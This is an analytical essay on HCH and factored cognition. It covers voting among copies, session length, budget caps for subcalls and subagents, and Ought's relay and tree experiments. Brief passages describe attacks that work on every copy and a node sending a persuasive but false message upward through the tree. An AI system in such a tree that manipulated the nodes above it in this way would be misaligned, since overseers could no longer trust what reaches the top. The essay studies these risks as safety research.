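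Copies of one person have roughly equal abilities, which helps, because a much cleverer saboteur could slip a subtle flaw past the others. But they can still fail to agree. In another of Christiano's examples, each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies can't recognize good answers other than their own, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. In work that takes several steps, a group that adopts one copy's first step may not know the plan behind it, and is stuck if that copy later fails. The copies need to agree on notes that any of them could continue from.

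Discussion of this kind takes time, and Christiano wasn't sure whether the group could make up for the thinking each copy loses. If it takes three minutes, a 15-minute node has seven useful minutes left instead of ten, and the total rises from 1,125 hours to about 1,600. The same three minutes make little difference to an eight-hour node. This kind of checking therefore takes the largest share of time from nodes with short budgets, which need it most.

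Christiano also gives a condition for the whole process to make progress. Suppose a round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises ability by Δ′, while a round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and lowers ability by Δ. Alternating between them can improve both as long as

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, if R′ is 100 and R is 10, each round of capability amplification needs two rounds of reliability amplification to restore the lost reliability. The capability round therefore has to add more than twice the ability that one reliability round removes. He thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that some method would meet this condition. If none does, he warned, cascading failures could be fatal to the idea of building a capable system from weaker parts.

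Some training methods can tolerate occasional human mistakes. If a person scores a model's actions on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives a wrong score 1% of the time, the average score changes by only about 0.01, which shouldn't make a terrible action look attractive. A model trained to imitate people directly doesn't have this protection.

### When the copies share a flaw

Voting can't stop an attack, because an attack works on every copy, and it can't correct an ordinary mistake that every copy makes. Even a small share of such mistakes matters. Suppose that one in ten failures in the 15-minute tree comes from a misunderstanding that every copy shares, and the rest are random. A majority of three then brings the chance of success to 86%, rather than the 99.6% it would reach if all failures were random. Adding more copies doesn't help, because almost all the remaining failures are shared.

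Voting makes a wrong answer more likely on a question that people usually get wrong. If each copy has a 60% chance of choosing the same wrong answer, a majority of three chooses it about 65% of the time. When mistakes are spread over many wrong answers, the right answer can win with much less than half the votes, but copies of one person are more likely than strangers to make the same mistake.

A designer can make failures less alike by using different people, rewording the question or asking for different methods. This helps with misreadings, but it can't supply knowledge that everyone in the tree lacks.

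### What can go wrong in a long session

So far, nothing in the arithmetic favours a short T. Suppose that a session of T minutes fails with probability a + cT, where a is the risk from the handover and c the constant risk per minute. If o is the overhead in minutes, W minutes of useful work produce on average

W(a + cT) / (T − o)

failures, and this number always falls as T grows. An argument for short sessions on grounds of error therefore has to assume that people become less reliable as the session goes on. We can represent this by adding a term gT² to the risk of each session. The best length is then

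T = o + √(o² + (a + co)/g).

Suppose the overhead is five minutes, the handover risk is 0.1%, the constant risk is zero, and tiredness adds 1% to the risk of an eight-hour session. The best T is then about 157 minutes, which gives an 81% chance of no failure. That chance is 22% with 15-minute sessions, 73% with one-hour sessions and 70% with eight-hour sessions. If tiredness adds 4% instead, the best T falls to 81 minutes. These numbers are only illustrative, but the formula shows that very short sessions are best only if reliability declines very quickly or handovers carry almost no risk.

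Psychologists have known since the 1940s that attention declines with time on task, particularly in dull monitoring work, where people often start missing signals within the first half hour. They still dispute whether this happens because sustained effort uses up a limited mental resource or because people get bored and stop finding the effort worthwhile. If boredom is the main cause, someone working on an interesting problem may last much longer than someone watching a screen, and a tree that gives people tiny mechanical tasks could tire them sooner than one with longer and more varied tasks. A person with eight hours could spread them over several days, if the designer accepts some thinking between sessions.

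Long sessions can also lead to fixation. Someone who has spent six hours on an approach may be reluctant to give it up, while a fresh node has no such attachment. This advantage of short sessions is limited. If the approach is the first one that would occur to this person, the fresh node will probably start with it too, unless the notes explain why it failed. A node that reads notes in favor of the approach may also become fixated on it.

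Over much longer periods, a person's values may also change. People who compare HCH to one person thinking for 10,000 years assume that this person would keep their good intentions. One supporter of HCH noted that this isn't guaranteed for either the tree or the person. Someone who lived that long might come to want things their younger self would find appalling.

Resetting people limits this kind of drift. If T is one day, nobody in the tree is more than a day of experience away from the person the designer chose, even if the tree does millions of years of work. Changes can still build up, but only through the notes people write. Resetting also prevents changes we might want. One participant in HCH discussions thought long reflection on values was among the tasks least suited to HCH, unless each node had much more than a day, because people would need to change significantly in the process.

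A critic of HCH preferred to simulate people reflecting for a long time in roughly their ordinary circumstances. He argued that their reflection might go wrong, but no more than it would have anyway, whereas any departure from it needs an argument that it doesn't introduce new mistakes. Frequent resets would need such an argument because they are a large departure from how people ordinarily reflect.

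### What haste leaves out

Experiments on simple choices show fairly consistently that people make more errors when pushed to answer faster. It is less clear how far this applies to a T of 15 minutes. Most of these choices take about a second, and on hard problems people's slowest answers are often their worst, because they hesitate most when they don't know. Extra time should help someone who could find the answer with more care, but not someone who has no idea how to proceed.

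Haste does more predictable harm by leaving less room for checks that take a fixed amount of time. Suppose it takes five minutes to find out what a reply is for and whether it makes sense. That is half of the useful time in a 15-minute node, 9% in a one-hour node and 1% in an eight-hour node. A hurried person will be tempted to skip the check. They may also split the question badly or forget to tell the parent how far to rely on the answer, and Ought identifies both as ways for a flaw to spread.

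Skipping the check is most dangerous when the task itself is harmful. A node that receives the question "When is this building empty?" might be helping to plan repairs or a burglary. Someone with a day could ask why the parent wants to know, or use a command Ought describes to read the workspaces above their own. Someone with 15 minutes will probably assume the purpose is innocent. Reading more context takes time and also exposes the node to more text that could contain an attack, so guarding against this hazard weakens the defence that short inputs provide.

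Ought suggests keeping workspaces open after a node has answered, so that later workers can make small improvements to a hasty reply. Whenever somebody changes an answer, the system marks the work that relied on it as out of date, and another worker revises that work. Workers can therefore improve an answer more than once without any of them getting more than 15 minutes, but each revision adds another handover.

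Some failures may not look like mistakes to anyone at the time, because every node does something sensible in its own context and nobody sees the whole tree. Ought's answer is a command, "reflect", that turns the entire tree into data that nodes can inspect through pointers. But Ought recognizes that judging a large tree in small pieces is probably hard for the same reasons as solving the original problem that way. A tree that isn't yet good at solving problems in small pieces may be unable to use "reflect" to improve.

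### Checking and bureaucracy

An ideal HCH has no limit on its call budget, so it could devote nearly all of its effort to checking, and one defender imagines a share of more than 99%. The top node would pass a difficult question unchanged to something like a scientific community, where many teams try different approaches and criticize each other's work, and where any node can look up the context of an ambiguous instruction. At 99%, the 1,500 working nodes of the 15-minute tree need about 150,000 nodes in total, or 37,500 hours of work. The defender adds that, for a trained system, this checking might only multiply the human time used in training by a constant, because later models would learn from the checked answers.

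An alignment researcher who had worked in several growing companies thought this missed why bureaucracies fail. Supporters of HCH often blame office politics, which copies of one person should largely avoid. In his experience, most officials are decent people trying to help, and the main problem is a lack of information. It is hard to divide a problem into parts that people can work on separately, and hard to tell who has done good work without already knowing the subject. He pointed out that government intelligence agencies already resemble HCH, since they exist to inform the person at the top. He saw no sign that they work better than other bureaucracies.

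He also argued that more checking can't remove the central difficulty. Someone who can't tell an expert from a convincing fraud probably can't tell who is able to judge experts, so asking more people still leaves them unsure whom to trust. Similarly, if the top node's question doesn't express what that person wants, nobody below can discover this by studying the question more carefully. These are shared flaws in the sense above. If one failure in ten is shared, the 150,000 nodes would still succeed only about 86% of the time, hardly better than with three copies per question.

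Christiano's worry about ideas that are good at spreading applies to answers too. A node far down the tree might ignore its task and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with a persuasive argument attached. Most such messages will go no further, but an enormous tree will produce many of them, and people will pass upward the ones they find hardest to ignore, whether or not they are true. The researcher expected a tree of copies of himself to watch for this, but he didn't trust his confidence, since most people probably believe that a bureaucracy of copies of themselves would do better than real bureaucracies.

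Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH for other reasons, thought that this case relied too heavily on existing institutions. Economic models of why organizations are inefficient mostly assume that their members have conflicting interests. With shared interests and unlimited free labour, it isn't obvious what would still go wrong. Another participant answered with an example from his shared house during the Covid pandemic. The residents trusted each other to be honest, but spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They stopped when they agreed that each person would pay the house a set price for the risk they took. From the price, residents could tell how much their actions could harm the others, which they hadn't been able to tell through goodwill alone. Dai accepted that such information takes a lot of work to produce, but a tree with free labour can do that work.

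Rohin Shah was also more hopeful, and expected many copies of himself to do much better than one, as long as they had time to get used to a procedure and adapt it to their needs. A human organization has to train each new employee, but an AI model can be prepared once and reused at every node of a tree.

An engineer with long experience of design teams gave the most direct objection to a short T. He wrote that ten people can design a better product than one only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with largely overlapping knowledge of the whole. For example, the best solution to a problem with a laser may be in the software, or in discovering that the customer needs something else. He was sure the project would collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

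The defender and his critic traced much of their disagreement to whether the people in the tree would discover the necessary safeguards themselves. The defender was fairly confident that a hand-picked team would, given a couple of weeks and access to its own HCH. The critic replied that outsiders can't tell a tree that fails to ask the right questions from one that succeeds unless somebody already knows what those questions are. He was more optimistic about people who could run experiments, since they could find out from the results when they were wrong. Even the defender's hopeful case assumes two weeks of thinking time, which at 40 working hours a week is about 300 times Ought's 15 minutes.

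## Dividing a budget among subquestions

A finite call budget B has to be divided among the nodes. The top node can't assign every call itself because it doesn't know which subquestions will come up three levels down. Each node therefore decides how much of its own budget to pass on, usually before it has seen any answers.

### Caps and refunds

Ought attaches a budget to each workspace. A node that makes a subcall sets a cap on how many calls the subcall may use. The answer comes back with a count of the calls actually used, and the node's budget falls by only that number. Ought credits the rule to Christiano's code for ALBA, an early version of his amplification proposal.

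Suppose a node has 100 calls for subquestions. It asks the first with a cap of 40, and the helper and everyone below it use 25, so 75 remain. It asks the second with a cap of 50. The helper uses all 50 without finding an answer, which leaves 25.

Asking the second question again with 25 calls makes little sense if the new helper has to start from nothing, since 50 calls have just failed. A second attempt might work if the first helper left notes behind a pointer and explained what was missing. The node could also ask a narrower question, look for a way to answer its own question without the second one, or reply with what it has and point out the gap. Any leftover calls go back to its parent, who may have a better use for them. The right choice depends on why 50 calls weren't enough, so a helper that runs out of calls should at least report how far it got.

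Christiano allowed for this in a scheme based on strong HCH, the variant with follow-up messages. The first node starts with, say, a billion operations and uses one each time it looks at a piece of data or sends a message. A node that runs out must reply at once, but it can reply with an error message that explains the overrun and asks for more. Every message must also carry some budget to its recipient, so a parent who returns to the same node 100 times must supply budget 100 times. If a saved node kept its leftover budget instead, a parent could return to that saved state repeatedly and spend the same budget each time.

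Caps also guarantee that the tree ends, provided that each node counts itself as one call and passes on no more than it has left. With a budget of 100 calls, including its own, a node can give a helper at most 99, and that helper can give at most 98, so no path can exceed 100 levels. Hugh can still forward his question unchanged, but the chain must end after 99 forwards.

The deductions are just as necessary, because they limit the tree under a node with a budget of 100 calls to at most 100 nodes. Without them, that node could make two subcalls with a cap of 99 each, each of those helpers could make two with a cap of 98, and so on, until the tree had 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 nodes, or about 10³⁰.

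Refunds are most useful when a node asks its questions one at a time. In the example, the node could have given the second question up to 75 calls, because it already knew that the first had used only 25. If it had asked both at once, it would have had to set aside 40 calls for the first, leaving at most 60 for the second. Asking in parallel shortens the wait, but it reserves calls that some helpers won't need.

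### Four ways to set the caps

Under Ought's accounting, the node chooses the size of each cap. The table compares some ways of choosing it in a made-up case where a node has 300 calls for four subquestions. Three of them need 10 calls each and the fourth needs 150, but the node doesn't know this. Unless the table states otherwise, a new attempt can't reuse work from a failed one.

| Rule | Calls spent | Fourth question |
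|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of 75, one attempt each | 105 | unanswered |
| Equal shares of 75, then a second attempt with everything left | 255 | answered |
| Shares that match the true difficulty | 180 | answered |
| 10 calls each, doubled after every failure, starting afresh | 180 | unanswered, with too few calls left |
| 10 calls each, raised as needed, continuing the same work | 180 | answered |
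| Common pool | 180 | answered, if the other three leave enough |

To divide a budget equally, a node only has to know how many subquestions it will ask, so a simple program can set the caps. But the shares shrink quickly. If the top node has 1,000 calls and every node asks four subquestions, nodes on the second level get 249 calls each, and those on the next three levels get 62, 15 and 3. The tree reaches about five levels, because someone with 3 calls can't ask four more questions. Adding another level takes roughly four times the budget.

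Equal shares suit work that divides into similar pieces, such as reading a book in sections. They leave too little for a question whose difficulty is concentrated in one place. Suppose that at every level three of the four subquestions are easy and the fourth contains the real problem. With equal shares, the node working on the real problem at the fifth level gets 3 calls. If each node above it had given 10 calls to each easy question and the rest to the hard one, it would have gotten 876.

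Giving more time to harder questions requires estimating their difficulty before anyone has answered them, which is hard for a person with 15 minutes and no knowledge of the subject. *AgentBalance* (2025), a method for designing teams of language-model agents within limits on cost and delay, shows what a systematic estimate can require. Its difficulty estimator learns from eight datasets in which several models have already attempted each question. It rates a question as easier when a larger share of the models answered correctly, and further training then adjusts the estimator towards cost-effective choices.

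People running a tree could keep similar records of how many calls past questions used. These would help with familiar kinds of question, but much less with the new kinds that someone might want a large tree for. Errors also compound with each round of delegation. If each node gives the hard part half of what it should, the hard part has a sixteenth of the right amount after four rounds.

A node that can't see how to divide its question may pass nearly the whole budget to one helper, who does the same. A budget of 1,000 calls can then become a chain of 1,000 people who work 15 minutes each in turn, for a total of 250 hours. A rule that no subcall may get more than half of its parent's budget limits the tree to ten levels, but some subquestions need more than half.

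For workspaces that stay open after the first reply, Ought suggests starting each one with a "null answer" and a small part of its parent's budget. The parent can increase that budget later, which brings in another worker, and unused calls can return to the parent. Ought calls this its best guess, since it isn't obvious how budgets should work when nobody ever closes a workspace.

If a node gives subquestions small grants and increases them later, it doesn't need to predict difficulty, but it does need to judge from a partial answer whether more calls would help. This approach tends to cut off lines of work that would show nothing for a long time and then succeed. It also takes up the node's time, because the node has to read a partial answer and make another decision before each increase.

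A common pool avoids dividing the budget by having everyone draw on one global limit. But the subquestions that start first can empty the pool. In the table, the fourth question gets its 150 calls only if the other three use no more than 150 between them. Copies of one person have no selfish reason to take too much, but each sees only one workspace and can't tell whether a question elsewhere in the tree needs the calls more. A pool also makes the quality of an answer depend on how much of the budget the rest of the tree has already used. The same question could get a careful answer early and a poor one later, which makes it riskier to store answers for reuse.

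Caps can instead lead to hoarding, because a careful node keeps some of its budget in case a subcall fails. If every node holds back a fifth of its budget, only 41% of the original budget is left to pass on after four rounds of delegation. The reserves become available only after the nodes at the bottom have finished with too little time. Generous caps with refunds reduce this problem, at least for questions that a node asks in sequence.

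Choosing caps also takes up node time. At the earlier estimate of 2.5 minutes of overhead per subcall, a 15-minute node could make four subcalls. If choosing a cap adds half a minute to each, the node can make only three, and after five rounds of delegation the lowest level has 243 nodes instead of 1,024. For people with 15 minutes, it therefore seems better to have a program set equal shares and to choose caps themselves only for obvious exceptions. Someone with a day has enough time to think about how to divide the budget.

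### Where the next minute helps most

How much a good division is worth depends on how quickly answers improve with time. Suppose two subquestions have answers whose quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

1 − exp(−t/10) and 1 − exp(−t/30)

after t minutes of work. Both improve quickly at first and then level off, but the second takes three times as long to reach any given quality. We want to divide 60 minutes so that the two qualities add up to as much as possible.

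At the best split, one more minute must be worth the same on either question, since otherwise we could gain by moving a minute from one to the other. The value of an extra minute is the slope of the curve, so if the quick question gets t₁ minutes,

exp(−t₁/10)/10 = exp(−(60 − t₁)/30)/30.

Taking logarithms gives t₁ = 7.5 × (2 + ln 3), or about 23 minutes, which leaves 37 minutes for the slow question. The total quality is 1.61, compared with 1.58 when each question gets 30 minutes. The next table repeats the calculation for other time budgets.

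| Total time | Quick question | Slow question | Quality with the best split | Quality with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 15 minutes | 12 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 33 minutes | 16.5 | 16.5 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 60 minutes | 23 | 37 | 1.61 | 1.58 |
| 120 minutes | 38 | 82 | 1.91 | 1.86 |

The harder question should get more time than the easier one only when the total budget exceeds about 33 minutes. Below that, the easier question should get most of the time, and below 11 minutes it should get all of it, because even the last minute spent on it is worth more than the first minute spent on the harder question.

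The gain from a perfect split is also modest. With a 60-minute budget, it equals about two and a half minutes of extra work, so a node that spends five minutes finding the best split would do better to divide the hour equally. The gain would be larger with more subquestions or greater differences between them.

Adding the qualities makes sense if each answer is useful without the other. If the parent needs both, and we read each quality as an independent chance of being right, we should multiply them. The best split of an hour is then about 22 and 38 minutes, which is close to the previous split and gives a 64% chance of success, compared with 60% for equal shares. The best split changes much more when the budget is small. With ten minutes, the split that maximizes the sum gives the slow question no time, so the parent has no chance of success, while a nearly equal split gives the parent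 about a 6% chance.

*ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) uses the same kind of curve to divide money among language-model agents that plan a program, break it into parts, write it and refine it. A controller model estimates how much text each phase must produce to reach about half its potential quality, and how much to reach about 90%. (The corresponding times would be 7 and 23 minutes for the first question above, and 21 and 69 minutes for the second.) An algorithm fits a curve to each pair of estimates and searches for the split at which an extra dollar is worth the same in every phase that gets any money.

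They compared this with asking the same controller model to divide the money directly. On 150 programming tasks, with half the money an unlimited run would have used, the better of their two versions kept 94.4% of the unlimited run's quality, and the direct division kept 88.1%. The better version multiplies the qualities of the phases but assumes that a phase with no money still passes on something usable, so the algorithm can skip a phase without ruining the result. This assumption would often fit a tree too, since a node can usually guess the answer to a question it doesn't have time to ask.

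The result suggests that a node does better to estimate difficulty and let a program calculate the shares than to pick the shares itself. Equal shares can still work well. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen applied the method to a three-phase system for answering questions, it arrived at nearly equal shares, which were close to the best available. Their setting is also easier than HCH, because the phases are the same for every task and the experimenters used tests to select the best program from each run. They did this for both methods, so it doesn't explain the difference, but it does ensure that further refinement never lowers the score. A parent in a tree has no such tests and may replace a good answer with a later, worse one.

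A node that sees only its own question can't know how much the top node's answer depends on that question. This makes it hard to extend the equal-value rule to a common pool, where a node could make another call only if it expected the call to improve the top node's answer by at least a minimum amount set by the designer.

The rule also assumes that each extra minute or call is worth less than the one before, which isn't true of proofs. If two lemmas each need 40 calls and a node has 60, it can prove neither by splitting the calls equally, but it can prove one by giving that lemma 40.

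### When nobody knows how much a question needs

An anytime algorithm's answer improves gradually as it runs. Some anytime algorithms are interruptible: they can stop at any moment and return the best answer so far. A contract algorithm needs its running time set at the start, and may have nothing useful to return if stopped early.

A node with a fixed budget works to a contract, even when its helpers can stop at any time, because it plans its subquestions around that budget. Suppose the node with 60 minutes plans to spend 23 on the quick question and then 37 on the slow one, but has to reply after 30. Its total quality is 1.10, but would have been only 0.63 if it had started with the slow question. If it had known in advance that it had only 30 minutes, it would have divided them almost equally and reached 1.17.

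*Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) proposes making a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly, with run lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If it is interrupted at any point after the first unit of time, the longest completed run has taken at least a quarter of the elapsed time. No other schedule on a single processor guarantees more than a quarter.

The same schedule works for a subcall when the node doesn't know how many calls it needs. The node grants 1 call, then 2, then 4, and starts the question afresh after each failure. Suppose the question needs u calls, and the first grant that is large enough is 2ᵐ. The grant before it was too small, so 2ᵐ⁻¹ < u. All the grants together come to

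1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵐ = 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1 < 4 × 2ᵐ⁻¹ < 4u.

The total is therefore always less than four times what the question needed. A question that needs 33 calls comes close to this limit. The grant of 32 fails, the grant of 64 succeeds, and the total is 127, or 3.8 times 33. If a question needs 32 calls, the total is 63.

Multiplying by something other than two gives a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, give the worst case for grants that grow by a factor of a as

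a²/(a − 1),

which is 4 for doubling and 4.5 for tripling.

Ought's refunds improve on this. If the last subcall returns whatever it doesn't use, the node spends less than 2u calls on the failed attempts and u on the successful one, so the total stays below 3u. For the question that needs 33 calls, the total falls from 127 to 96. If each attempt could continue from the previous one's notes without loss, the failed attempts would add nothing to the total. Keeping workspaces open has this advantage, though the new workers would still have to read the notes.

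The overhead of restarting multiplies when nodes do it at every level. A helper that restarts its own subcalls may need four times as many calls as the work requires, and a parent that restarts the helper may need four times that. After four rounds of delegation, the worst case is 256 times the necessary budget, or 81 times with refunds. A tree should therefore restart questions at only a few levels, or store the answers from failed attempts for the next attempt to use.

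A node can use fewer calls if it has a rough estimate of how many a question needs. Angelopoulos and Kamali study the case where a prediction is available but may be wrong. A node that doubles its grants and expects a question to need 32 calls can make one grant exactly 32. If the estimate is right, it uses less than twice the calls needed. A node that triples its grants and expects to need 36 calls can grant 4, 12 and 36. This uses less than 1.5 times the calls needed if the estimate is right, but up to 4.5 times if it is wrong. Under both schedules, an estimate that is one call too low sends the node on to the next, much larger grant. It is safer to aim somewhat above the estimate and accept using slightly more calls when the estimate is right.

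Records of past questions could support a more precise plan. Zilberstein et al., in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, work out the best sequence of runs when the deadline is uncertain but its probabilities are known. The equivalent for a tree would be a table of how often questions of a certain kind needed 10, 50 or 200 calls. If nine in ten need fewer than 20, it makes no sense to start with a grant of 1.

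### Budgets for language-model subagents

Developers of systems in which one language model delegates to others face the same choices, and some have published their rules. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and creates subagents to carry out parts of it. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and kept searching when they already had enough. Anthropic found that agents were poor at judging how much effort a task deserved, so it specified how much to use in their instructions.

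Simple fact-finding gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, such as web searches. A direct comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, for a total of 20 to 60. Complex research may get more than ten subagents with clearly separate responsibilities. In effect, this divides the budget by expected difficulty, but the lead agent only has to decide which of three broad descriptions fits the task. The developers worked out the amounts beforehand from experience. A person at a node in an HCH tree would have no time to do that.

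Anthropic presents these amounts as guidance. After examining the first subagents' results, the lead agent can create more if it needs them, so it can start with a small budget and raise it later. According to its published instructions, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, it typically starts by running three subagents at once. The lead agent waits for the whole group to finish and can't redirect a subagent in the meantime, so if one finishes early while another is struggling, it can't move effort between them.

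Dividing the budget well doesn't help if the subquestions overlap. When the lead agent in Anthropic's system gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on sources and clear boundaries. A node in a tree would have to write all of this within T, so dividing the work carefully also makes each subcall take longer to write. Waste matters because these systems are expensive to run. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) as ordinary chats.

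A system can also learn its budgets by trial and error. *RCR-Router* (2025) chooses a limit of 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens for each agent in each round, based on the agent's role, recent token use and recent results, and on the stage of the task. After a complete run, the part of the system that sets the limits receives a score for the quality of the result, minus penalties for tokens and delay. This method needs many scored runs, so it suits tasks that recur and have a clear measure of success. The limit also determines how much stored material an agent can read, so in a tree it would correspond more to a cap on the workspace than to a share of B.

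Some tools set a hard ceiling regardless of what the agents decide. In Docker's software for running agents, users can set named limits on cost. When spending reaches one, the run ends with a message that identifies the limit, and users have to edit the configuration to continue. In Docker's sample message, the agent has spent $0.0312 of a $0.0300 limit, an overrun of 4%, presumably because the cost of a step isn't known until it is over. An HCH tree can avoid such overruns by counting whole calls, since a node knows before it makes a call whether its budget covers it. But a ceiling that simply ends the run would be a poor model for subcalls, because the helper that used 50 calls without finding an answer may have learned why the question was hard, and it needs enough budget left to write that down.

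## What trials with time-limited people and language models have found

Experiments can measure how much people can get done in a short T. A good test would give several groups the same problems with different values of T, allow each group the same total working time, and compare them with one person who works straight through. If each problem gets eight hours, it could go to 48 people for ten minutes each, eight people for an hour each, or one person for all eight hours. Nobody could work on the same problem twice, because a second turn would give them more than T.

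The test also needs 48 people who each start from scratch and never see anyone's notes. One lucky or skilled person can solve some problems in ten minutes, and without this group we couldn't tell such a solution from one that people built up together. Everyone should practise beforehand, since few people are used to working in such small pieces.

This would take many hours of work. If lone workers solved half the problems and people with ten minutes each solved a quarter, each group would need about 58 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With four groups and eight hours per problem, that comes to about 1,900 hours.

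The programmer who proposed the first of Ought's trials with people wanted to know how much slower work becomes when people do it in short turns, and how the slowdown depends on the length of a turn. He guessed that ten-second turns would be impossible and two-week turns quite a bit easier. But Ought mostly used one time limit per trial, and a different task for each, so nobody can compare the limits.

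### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

Ought ran the first trial, a relay, from September to November 2018. Each player got ten minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and programming. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked in a shared document and a code editor, then left, and a new player who had seen none of the work took over. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

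The relays were the iteration scheme from Ought's taxonomy carried out by real people, except that workers in the taxonomy know how many calls remain. A relay had no fixed length, so a player couldn't know whether zero or forty more people would follow.

Ought (2018) reported that players took 281 turns on 40 problems, about 47 hours in all, and solved four. The low success rate may partly reflect a lack of time, since the average problem got only seven turns, or 70 minutes. A player working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes, so some relays stopped before even a lone player would have finished.

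The players probably lost a lot of time to the format, though. Twenty-five of the problems got at least five turns, or 50 minutes. If we assume that lone solving times are spread evenly between 20 and 90 minutes, a lone player would solve 43% of the problems in 50 minutes, or about 11 of those 25. The relays solved four problems in total. This comparison is rough, because Ought didn't time lone players on the same problems, and some of the volunteers couldn't have solved them alone.

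The four solutions also don't prove that the notes helped. There was one solution per 70 turns, so if one turn in 70 went to someone who could solve the whole problem in ten minutes, we would expect four solutions even if the players had ignored each other's work.

The histories of individual problems are more informative. On a problem called Prize Strings, players built quickly on earlier work and got the right answer. Seven players made good progress on a second problem without finishing it. A third counts as unsolved after 13 attempts, although the players' answer was off by only 0.00000001.

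The longest relay had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a problem about numbers that contain every digit. Their program kept a record of which digits a number had used, but one line failed to mark the first digit, and the mistake was still there at the end. A player with ten minutes to understand both the problem and the program had little chance of finding it. Ought lists testing each part of a program among the strategies that seemed to help, and a good test might have exposed this bug to someone who hadn't understood the rest.

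Players also found it useful to restate the problem more simply for the next person and to keep a task list showing which tasks were ready to start. Some began to label their notes or strike them through so that newcomers knew what to skip. This didn't always work. One player remembers opening a ten-page document that described everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. At 400 words a page, it would take 20 minutes to read, twice the length of a turn.

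The same player felt most useful when someone had left a small, self-contained job. On a problem about primes, the job was to write a fast primality test, which took about ten minutes and required no understanding of the larger problem. Ten minutes could therefore be enough to do a well-defined piece of work, but defining the next piece could take longer.

A reader of the results suggested telling one in every few players to only organize the notes. Players in at least one relay had already come up with this themselves. Longer explanations may not help, however. Researchers studying how people pass on strategies for using a tool found that passing on a theory of why it works could make the next person do worse, perhaps because that person experimented less.

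Most players were also beginners at this kind of work. Ought noticed that people needed several turns before they stopped trying to get as far as they could alone and started preparing the work for the next player. The 98 people who signed up took 281 turns in total, an average of fewer than three each. A few regulars took many of those turns, so many others must have left before they learned to work this way.

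### Disagreement over the relay

The alignment researcher who doubted that a bureaucracy of copies would work took the relay as confirmation. A participant had told him that players spent their turns catching up, repeated each other's work and made little cumulative progress. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. If most of the solutions were produced this way, they are evidence of one player's skill, not evidence that factored cognition works.

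His account fits the long, messy documents but not Prize Strings, where players did build on each other's work. Ben Goldhaber, who ran the relays for Ought, concluded only that the groups hadn't found the problems easy. He couldn't tell whether this was because of the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

Rohin Shah predicted much of the result before anyone played. The game's inventor had given the example of finding the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes, and was 75% confident that he could solve it alone in five hours. Shah expected a relay to take more than 50 times as long, or over 250 hours and 1,500 turns, unless one of the players was an expert who could solve it in a single turn. Shah thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible. He later said that 30 minutes per person would have made him significantly more optimistic, even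 about somewhat harder problems.

Shah's exception for experts is important because a difference in skill can matter far more than a difference in T. Someone who thinks of sorting the digits can write a short program that goes through the cubes in order, sorts each one's digits, and counts how often each sorted string appears. An experienced programmer could do this in ten minutes. In a relay among strangers, it is partly luck whether the right person turns up. HCH removes this luck because every node is the same person, but if that person would never think of sorting the digits, 1,500 copies may not either.

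Shah also thought the players could have done significantly better if they had designed a protocol in advance. As he remembered it, Ought deliberately tested the hardest cases. Another researcher said Ought preferred experiments that would support an argument for safety if they succeeded over ones that would rule out factored cognition if they failed. If so, the relay's poor result is weak evidence against the hypothesis.

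The critic replied that ordinary companies provide far more evidence than any experiment, and at much lower cost. He argued that the approach fails if people keep running into real problems that they can't divide well, because it needs the large majority of problems to be divisible. One commenter objected that the value of start-ups rises roughly in proportion to their number of employees. The critic answered that 100 people can of course do more in a month than one person can, but that the question is whether they can do it when nobody is allowed to do a large part of the work alone. He is right, but this also weakens his evidence from companies, because their employees spend months or years on a project. A company that divides its work badly has never tried to do that work in ten-minute turns, so it is weak evidence about T.

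He made a similar prediction about "sandwiching", an experiment in which a person without expert knowledge works with a language model that has it, and researchers compare the pair's result with an expert's. He expected such pairs to do worse than the expert, just as a business owner with a good lawyer usually ends up with a worse contract than an owner who knows the law. Another commenter replied that sandwiching can score any method of supervising a model, as long as the researchers hold back the right answers for checking. Dividing the problem is only one method they could try, the commenter said, so sandwiching isn't really a test of it.

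### Ninety seconds per question

At the end of 2018, Ought also tested workers arranged in a tree, as in HCH, rather than in a line, as in a relay. It ran seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 people each. The participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations, and contributed about 50 hours in total, including time for discussing strategy. They answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, in all but one session. They worked under time limits in every session except the last, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

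Mosaic, the software for these sessions, showed each person one workspace at a time and could give each workspace a time budget. Both working on a question and passing time to a subquestion used up the budget, so a person who thought for another minute left a minute less for the subquestions. The participants hadn't agreed on whether to use up a budget or return time they couldn't use well.

Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in the tree, which is at least six times as long. If these are hours on the clock and several people worked on a question at once, the total working time grew by even more. Sessions lasted only an hour, so participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought blamed the overhead, and was confident that the same people could learn to solve the questions reliably with more practice and more total time. Its overall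 impression was that factored cognition is "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

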